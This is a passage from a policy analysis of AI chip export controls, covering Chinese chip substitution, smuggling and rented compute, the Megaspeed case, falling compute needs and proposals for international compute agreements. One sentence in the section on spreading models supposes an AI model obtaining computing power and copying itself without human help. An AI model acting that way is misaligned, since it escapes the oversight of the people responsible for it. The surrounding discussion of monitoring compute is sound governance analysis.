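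The clearest sign that controls encourage substitutes comes from a 2007 rule. BIS proposed in 2006 to restrict exports to China in 77 categories of goods with military uses, but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Importers of the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications for related technology rose by 361 per cent. Cao and colleagues found a similar but much smaller increase among Chinese firms with technology that the listed companies' fields relied on.

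Research reviewed by Albertson and colleagues found that Chinese companies targeted by American controls replaced lost American suppliers with suppliers from China and other countries. After the 2007 rule, though, total imports of the restricted goods fell by 55.4 per cent, so sellers in other countries did not make up for the lost American supply.

The studies suggest that restrictions shrink the companies that lose a foreign input and help Chinese companies that might supply it. How far this applies to AI chips is uncertain, because a patent does not show that a company can make the product, and many of the goods restricted in 2007 were probably easier to make than high-bandwidth memory. The October 2022 chip controls are also harder to study in this way because they applied to the whole country and left no comparable Chinese companies unaffected.

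### What the controls added to an older programme

China began trying to build its own chip industry well before the 2022 controls. The state set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. The EUV project was part of an effort that had run for six years by 2025. But American pressure also began before 2022. Washington started urging the Dutch to block EUV sales in 2018, and BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. The programme therefore shows that China wanted independence before the 2022 controls, but it doesn't show what China would have done without any American restrictions.

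The largest addition to China's chip programme since 2022 has been a protected home market. China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's sales in 2022, according to Sixth Tone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, and Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports. American policy accounts for only part of this change, because Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. Huawei gains revenue from these customers, and it can also correct the software faults that developers find when they have to use Ascend chips.

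Two months after the controls, Reuters reported that China was also preparing a state support package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), according to ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*. The controls also changed the plans of companies they did not cover. An investor from a state fund said these companies should consider more Chinese or non-American equipment to reduce the risk from future sanctions.

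### Why banning chips differs from banning machines

A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many chips they can make. In any year their output is the smaller of two amounts:

output = min(D, S)

Huawei's AI chip sales are limited both by the demand that foreign sellers leave open and by what Chinese factories can supply. Suppose Chinese buyers want 5 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia sells them 4.5 million. Huawei can then sell only 0.5 million, even if it could make 0.9 million. A ban on Nvidia's chips would raise Huawei's sales to 0.9 million. Beyond that, the ban would help Huawei only by letting it charge more and invest the proceeds.

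These numbers are invented, but Huawei does seem to have reached its supply limit. This weakens the argument that the United States should sell Nvidia chips to China to hold Huawei back. Such sales would now add to China's total compute almost chip for chip and barely reduce Huawei's output. They might still slow improvements to Huawei's software by giving developers an easier alternative.

A ban on chipmaking machines has a similar side effect one step up the supply chain, where it gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market. SMIC had little reason to try an unproven Chinese lithography machine until ASML could no longer sell it a better one. But this incentive produces results more slowly because the machines are so hard to copy.

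The order of the bans made them less effective. The United States restricted AI chips in October 2022 but high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024. For more than two years, Huawei had a growing protected market and could still buy the memory it needed, and it stockpiled enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips. Park notes that Japan's 2023 restrictions on chipmaking equipment similarly followed a surge in exports to China. Huawei also evaded the controls to obtain some 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. Much of the apparently domestic output in 2024 and 2025 therefore consisted of foreign silicon and memory packaged in China.

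### A rival created or a rival delayed

CEPA argues that American pressure appears to be speeding up Chinese innovation while depriving American companies of revenue they need to stay ahead. The evidence on suppliers supports the claim about Chinese innovation, as does how quickly Huawei took over Nvidia's market in China.

The opposing view is that China would have built its industry anyway and that the controls have slowed it down. Reuters' sources with inside knowledge of the EUV project said restrictions had held back China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to controls on HBM and lithography.

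Huawei was already selling an AI chip in 2019, the Ascend 910, which TSMC made on one of the best processes then available. Without American restrictions, Huawei would probably still be using TSMC and buying memory from South Korea. It would have faster chips and more of them, and would compete more strongly with Nvidia, but it would depend on Taiwan and South Korea for every chip. The controls have probably left China with less compute but made it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

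The supplier states could have used Huawei's dependence on TSMC to set conditions for oversight, but they have mostly given up that leverage by cutting off supply. A comparison of chip speeds would miss this loss. China is still far from independent, since SMIC and CXMT rely heavily on foreign machines. Soon after the 2022 controls, ChinaTalk predicted that without American technology, SMIC would be unable to make 7-nanometre chips at scale for perhaps a decade or more. SMIC has done it much sooner, but with foreign equipment that it had already bought or could still buy, so nobody yet knows how it would manage without any.

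### Programmes in other countries

Many other governments have paid for chip factories since 2022. A new factory weakens the supplier states as a group only if it could keep running when they refused to supply it. None of the main programmes outside China comes close to producing such a factory.

The United States committed $52.7 billion to its chip industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024 and Nvidia's Blackwell processors there in 2025, although the early wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. As these factories move production from Taiwan to the United States, they gradually weaken Taiwan's ability to stop the world's supply by itself and strengthen Washington's position among the supplier states.

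Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government backing, plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. If it succeeds, Japan will have its own producer of leading chips, a stage of the supply chain that TSMC dominates. But Rapidus uses technology from IBM and EUV machines from ASML, so American and Dutch officials could stop it. Rapidus would increase Japan's influence over its partners without giving buyers a supplier outside the few states that control the supply chain.

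The European Union set out in 2023 to mobilise €43 billion and raise its share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, but the European Commission forecast a share of 11.7 per cent. In 2025 Intel cancelled its planned factory for advanced chips in Germany. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with three European companies, but it will make older chips, mainly for cars and industry. India's $10 billion programme also starts with older chips. Its largest project, a factory in Gujarat, relies on technology from its Taiwanese partner, Powerchip. Such factories could help in a shortage of car parts, but they cannot make a processor for training frontier models.

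The Gulf states have spent mostly on data centres, which they fill with American chips under American licences. Abu Dhabi's state investment company, Mubadala, controls a large chipmaker, GlobalFoundries, but GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because of the cost.

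## How smuggling, rented computing and better algorithms weaken control over chips

Chinese AI companies can use American-designed chips, smuggled into China or rented from foreign data centres, without waiting for Huawei to catch up. Better algorithms also let them do more with each chip. All of this would weaken the supplier states' position even if China never built an EUV machine.

### Chips that reach China outside the rules

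Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it collected court cases and press investigations about chips leaving legitimate suppliers, then adjusted the total down for false allegations and failed deliveries and up for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

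Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases account for 150,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro in March 2026, according to a senators' letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and prosecutors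 have charged nobody in that case.

Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. However, it started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the three estimates are not independent. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

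Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Tighter controls can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and left Chinese buyers with fewer legal options.

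Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds it unlikely that smugglers could supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the big American cloud companies. But smaller numbers still matter for oversight, because even 290,000 smuggled chips is about three times the number in a very large training run, and the supplier states don't know where the smuggled chips are.

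### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies may rent even more compute than smugglers bring in, but nobody has a good count. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King takes the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that went to China, to companies that don't rent out chips, and to American frontier developers. Chinese customers cannot be using all of the 9 million or so left to rent. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million, which would raise the compute available to China by at least 80 per cent.

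Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the 660,000 smuggled and 1 million rented brings the total to nearly 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese AI companies need, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same things. If these totals are roughly right, Chinese companies get more than half of their compute from smugglers and foreign data centres.

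Renting computing power was mostly legal until November 2026. 财经's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in a Chinese business magazine, says Chinese companies commonly train their models in South-East Asia and then run them in China. Data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor had contracts for less than 400 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and more than 2,300 megawatts by the time of the article. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American controls.

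It is not always obvious who is renting the chips. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of these chips in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary. Nscale, the British company that rented them out, got 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue from that subsidiary. The Financial Times later reported that Tencent would get access to 6,000 newer chips in Indonesia through Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

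A rented chip is much easier to oversee than a smuggled one, because the data centre stays connected to the customer. Renting weakens the supplier states' power to deny compute to Chinese companies, but it could give those states more information about how the companies use it. They have mostly not collected that information. As far as King knows, cloud providers do not tell the US government how much computing they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk argues that the government needs customer checks just to find out how its existing controls are failing.

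The November 2026 rule lets BIS license large rentals to Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays an account from three unnamed people that some of these companies were asking data centres to reserve capacity before the rules tightened. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would send Chinese customers to American ones, but the new rule applies wherever the data centre is. If BIS refuses most licences, some customers will probably turn to smugglers or Huawei instead, and an overseer would see less of their computing.

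### What the Megaspeed case shows about enforcement

Megaspeed, which rents out Nvidia chips, grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report relayed by Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

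Much of the public discussion treats the missing 50,000 chips as smuggled, which nobody has proved.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 GPUs are unaccounted for | Bloomberg's reporting | The US government has published no chip count |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Press reports and some members of Congress | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges are known |
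| The Commerce Department stopped investigating after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its investigators | The New York Times | Commerce officials deny that senior staff interfered |
| Megaspeed poses a "significant risk" of diversion | BIS | Official basis for listing the company, not a finding that it diverted chips |

The Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案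 美轉刑事調查*, describes the competing account in The New York Times and the department's denial.

BIS finally put Megaspeed on the Entity List in a rule it filed on 23 November 2026, together with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS based the rule on risk and did not allege that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba, which owns one of the other companies, Apex, says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

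The delay is the clearest evidence of weak enforcement, because it does not depend on whether Megaspeed is guilty. Nvidia stopped selling to the company 17 months before BIS listed it, and in the meantime other suppliers could deal with it without breaching the Entity List. BIS acted only after the case had become a public scandal, and it is hard to tell from outside whether new evidence or publicity prompted the listing.

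An inventory can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, which makes it harder to identify the final user, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. If the chips had supported location checks, those checks might have shown within days whether they had been diverted.

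American enforcement has had more success elsewhere. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. But prosecutors have to prove what happened to particular chips, while an overseer who suspected a secret training run would need to act on much weaker evidence. BIS can act on such evidence by adding a company to the Entity List, though it risks cutting off an innocent one.

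### How quickly compute requirements fall

The third problem would remain even if BIS caught every smuggler. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. Researchers improve it with better model designs, data and training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, a capability that now takes C₀ operations will take

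C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. Barnett reports estimates of g from 3 to 60. A training run of 10²⁶ operations now takes roughly 100,000 H100s a month, at 40 per cent of their top speed. The table shows what the same capability would take later.

| g | After one year | After three years | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 for a month |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 100 for a month |
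| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 for two weeks |

The low and high ends of the range differ 20-fold after one year and 8,000-fold after three. At the low end, a data centre capable of the run would still be fairly easy to find, but at the high end, controlling chip sales would be pointless.

Estimates can differ this much because researchers can use the same name for different measurements. For example, they may define equal capability differently. A model's error in predicting text is a stable measure, but scores on reasoning tests can improve much faster because developers have found ways to train specifically for reasoning. Some may also train on material that resembles the tests.

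The estimate also depends on which models' compute researchers count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ operations and a small one matches it a year later with 10²⁴. Counting only the small model's compute gives g = 100, but the small model could not have existed without the large one. Estimates also rise if researchers compare the new model that used the least compute with an old record-holding model, instead of measuring the average improvement across all models. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so a few guesses can shift the result.

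DeepSeek-V3 is a well-known example near the low end. According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, it matched GPT-4's performance in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the cost fell about 3.7-fold a year, partly because of better chips.

The higher estimates are relevant to controlling a dangerous capability because a group trying to repeat a leading developer's work can use that developer's published methods and perhaps its model's answers. The fair measure is therefore how much computing it takes to catch up. But a rate of 60 measured over a short period may not last three years, and planning on it would be as rash as planning on a rate of 3.

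### Training across many sites

Chip controls and monitoring are easier when a large training run has to happen in one data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the model, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, separate clusters train their own copies of the model and combine their changes less often, so slower links between sites are enough.

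This could undermine any rule that exempts small clusters. In the table's slowest case, the run needs 3,700 H100s after three years. Five clusters of about 750 each could provide them if the method lost no efficiency. The November 2026 rule counts data centres together if they operate as one, but an overseer has to find out that they do.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using their intelligence agencies. Each option has drawbacks. For example, monitoring smaller clusters would bring in many more universities and ordinary businesses, and a capable adversary might disguise its traffic. Leading AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on distributed training, so a government cannot assume that only a few developers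 know how to do it.

### When the finished model spreads

A trained model may need only a few chips to run, and the supplier states cannot recall the file that contains it. Ordinary training puts copies of a model's weights on many machines and saves more as it runs, so Barnett calls verifying that every copy has been deleted an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof logs might not help, because someone could extract the weights from the hardware without leaving a record.

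If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or a thief steals them, stopping its use could require monitoring even very small clusters. Authorities might keep a leak within a limited group, but they could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. A model that could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help would be even harder to contain.

Chips would still limit how many copies of an AI model people could run at once. That limit matters for uses that need millions of copies, such as automating much of an economy, but it matters very little if a single copy could help someone design a pathogen.

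### Barnett's pathways and how reversible they are

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on such development.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Operators defeat chip monitoring |
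| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods, including longer reasoning, bypass the limits | Distributed training advances; restrictions on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can act autonomously | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; threats of enforcement are weak |

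The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. States can in principle change their minds about inspections, for instance, but the H20 dispute suggests that China would not do so quickly. The broad pattern is more convincing. All five of the nearly irreversible pathways involve knowledge or software, which people can copy, while chokepoints mainly help with hardware. Supplier states can use their control over chip factories to make a dangerous model harder to train, but that control helps much less once someone has released the model.

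The pathways also reinforce one another. If g is 3, a hidden stock of 290,000 chips could, three years from now, train a model that would take 27 times as many chips today, even if no chips are added. Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. They could regularly interview researchers, since relatively few people can advance the frontier, but this would fail if AI systems took over the research. Restricting research would also go far beyond the export laws that give supplier states their present power.

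Barnett doesn't expect a reliable warning before a point of no return and advises governments to act early. They could track existing chips and sell small buyers cloud access instead of chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections. These measures would keep governments informed about hardware but wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

### Why large compute still matters

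The usual reply is that developers use the compute that better algorithms free up. IAPS argues that they train larger models and serve more users with it, and that no company working towards the most advanced AI has ever had enough compute. Chip shipments support this argument. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

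John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, claimed that chip scarcity helps Chinese developers by forcing them to innovate. IAPS replies that if having fewer chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs. Scarcity may well encourage more efficient methods, but developers with more chips can adopt those methods too once they become known.

Suppose a leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower and both use the same algorithms. Each can do g times as much with its chips a year later, so the ratio between them stays the same:

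(100 × g) ÷ (1 × g) = 100.

The leading developer still needs a huge data centre to stay ahead, and an overseer can still find it. Monitoring the largest systems will therefore probably keep covering the developers most likely to reach a new capability first.

It does not stop the follower from reaching an old one. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the follower can afford 10²⁴, better algorithms alone will close the gap in

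t = ln 100 ÷ ln g

years, which is 4.2 years for g = 3 and 1.1 years for g = 60. If the follower's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the times fall to 2.3 years and 11 months. The leader will have moved on by then, but the follower will have the dangerous capability all the same.

As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, a legal limit on training compute has to fall at the same rate to keep covering that capability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, which would bring many more developers under supervision. An unchanged limit would still cover the leading developers, most of them American companies that the US government could regulate without controlling foreign chip supplies.

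## Proposals that offer other states something in return

Smuggling, better algorithms and Chinese factories are weakening the supplier states' control over chips, so those states have a reason to trade some of it for an agreement while other countries still want what they sell. Three detailed proposals would do this in different ways. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would have the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would limit trade in AI to countries with adequate regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt.

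| | Chips for Peace | Certification of countries | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and democratic allies | A group of aligned states | United States and China |
| Main rule | Common safety standards for frontier AI | National licensing that meets a common standard | No training above 10²⁴ operations |
| What other states receive | AI services, computing capacity, training or cash | Trade in AI products and chips, help with monitoring | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
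| How breaches come to light | Inspections, reviews by other members, intelligence | Audits of each country's regulation | Inspectors in data centres, intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers |
| What follows | Expulsion, with loss of chips and models | Loss of the certificate and the trade | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, took the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

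Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI on their own territory, with standards aimed only at catastrophic risks, and monitor the largest computing providers to find out who was developing it. Second, members that gained most from AI would share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. Third, all members would keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models from non-members, except on terms they set jointly. The second commitment would compensate states for the burden of the other two, and the third would stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

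The first commitment would fill the largest gap in American export law by covering American developers. But O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. A central organisation would therefore publish standards, and each government would write them into its own law.

Recipient countries would help design the benefits from the start and choose among them. One country might want cheap access to finished models, while others might prefer cash or help adapting a model to local needs. O'Keefe thinks the offer has to be ambitious, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

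However, the penalty is lopsided, because Kenya would lose access to chips if it were expelled, whereas expelling the United States would cut off nearly everyone else. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but does not say how they would work. The plan also depends on governments regulating their own industries in good faith, and O'Keefe concedes that they may be lenient with national champions or with AI they develop themselves.

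### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving national regulators to deal with companies. A country might have to license three things: models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to account for their chips and turn away unlicensed developers. The two suggested thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

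If Brazil lost its certificate, members would stop importing products that contained Brazilian AI and stop selling Brazil chips. The import ban relies on the size of the members' markets rather than on chokepoints, so it would still have force if Chinese factories could supply everyone with chips. It would also give India or the European Union leverage that neither has in chip production. Its weakness is that software crosses borders more easily than goods do.

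Members could make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. States would then need political will to avoid punishing a breach, whereas under most treaties they need it to punish one. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow and the rule could break down.

The design borrows from existing bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which grey-lists or blacklists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries went there to train staff. The new organisation would offer similar help, and could monitor companies for governments that cannot afford a technical agency of their own. The home government would still impose any penalties.

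For buyers, the main flaw in the bargain is that they would need a certificate to import chips, but having one would not guarantee access. Malaysia could meet every standard and the United States could still refuse it chips for other reasons. The scheme also covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that defence exemptions recur across the countries it examined, so national laws would leave much the same gap.

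Trager and colleagues want national regulators to inspect leading developers, partly because international inspectors might learn and spread technical secrets. Other countries would therefore depend on American officials for most of what they knew about American developers.

### An agreement with China inside

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. That could take decades. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence and a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

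Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. A hidden cluster at that limit, again running at 40 per cent of its top speed, could reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days but would need five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would reduce that margin. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable.

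The American and Chinese governments would each check the other independently, because each would suspect the other of hiding chips. They would also have to find chips that had already been sold. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that these older chips can be ignored because new production will soon far outnumber them, since the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

Chokepoints matter less between the two main members in this plan than in the other designs, but they would make new chips easier to track and put pressure on countries that stayed out. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore compares the plan to a defensive alliance between former rivals and criticises the usual comparison with nonproliferation agreements.

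Only the United States and China would start with seats on the executive council. The council could add states with significant power or special leverage over AI, which might let in the Netherlands or Taiwan but probably not Kenya. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, "even if some are reluctant", because of the two countries' influence. Their plan would address China's exclusion by putting two states in charge of all the others, so it does little to answer objections about who makes the rules.

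The draft covers the two countries where most frontier AI development happens. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. But both governments would have to give up a technology they are competing to lead. The draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead and that the political will does not yet exist, so it proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

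### What middle powers could offer and ask for

Middle powers are influential countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI, such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states. Their recent proposals aim mainly to secure access or independence, and oversight is secondary.

The research organisation Forethought describes a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which allies would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for its best AI. Allies would worry that the United States might break the deal once superintelligence had made it strong enough to manage without them. One suggested remedy is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if access ends. Forethought places this much later, when governments understand how much is at risk. It would make the American promise more credible, but it would also give several governments the means to start a war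 in a dispute over the deal.

European proposals offer different goods. Some authors want Europe to attract American data centres with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. The policy writer Anton Leicht proposes combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that both ideas would make Europe more dependent, since it would hand over its strongest assets and still not control the models. That objection is strongest for assets that are hard to take back, such as data a company has already trained on, and weaker for subsidies, which a government can stop.

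Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every stage of AI and should not cut valuable ties, but need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. It sees robotics and industrial AI as their best opportunity. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) similarly looks for a "third path" between submission and self-sufficiency. It cites South Korea's response to Japan's 2019 chemical controls as a warning to governments that use trade to coerce others, though South Korea's later return to Japanese suppliers somewhat weakens the example.

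Other proposals would organise middle powers into a group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to advance such cooperation. In October 2026 a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to outline a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, argues that AI governance should be central to the charter.

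A more confrontational idea is a coalition that would deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Its members would share the burden of retaliation, but Washington could pressure them one at a time and reward the first to leave. To have any influence over the chip supply, the coalition would need the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan or Taiwan, and all four depend on American technology or protection.

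### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The closest historical test of these ideas began in May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on stricter terms for nuclear exports, and they published their guidelines in 1978. The seven included the Soviet Union, the West's main rival.

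The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China and Russia. It decides by consensus, its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own licences. Buyers generally have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and promise not to use what they buy for explosives.

Buyers could already point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Developing countries complained that a secretive cartel had met without them and narrowed what the treaty promised, especially for uranium enrichment plants. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same kind of plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

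Argentina, which had not joined the treaty, lost its supply of American enriched uranium for research reactors after the United States tightened its export law in 1978. It secretly began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu that year and announced its success in 1983. The plant was expensive and produced little, so a simple comparison of costs would not have predicted that Argentina would build it. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, a rival with its own enrichment programme, created a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' facilities. Mutual inspection and membership of the suppliers' group, which Argentina joined in 1994, brought it back into international nuclear cooperation.

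In 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the rule that buyers must accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India had nuclear weapons, remained outside the treaty and opened only its civilian facilities to inspectors. The United States wanted India as a partner and a customer, so it led the campaign for the exemption and overcame objections from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, but China kept building reactors there under what it called an earlier agreement.

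Only a few more countries have built nuclear weapons since 1974. Supplier controls probably helped, but so did the treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme, and their effects are hard to separate. The group's history suggests that rivals can coordinate as suppliers for decades, that large customers can obtain exceptions, and that a determined country can respond to being cut off by building a substitute, even an uneconomic one.

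### Where chips differ from uranium

The suppliers added their rules to a treaty already in force and an existing corps of inspectors. The group is therefore weak support for starting oversight without a universal treaty, though it shows that suppliers need not wait for every state to join.

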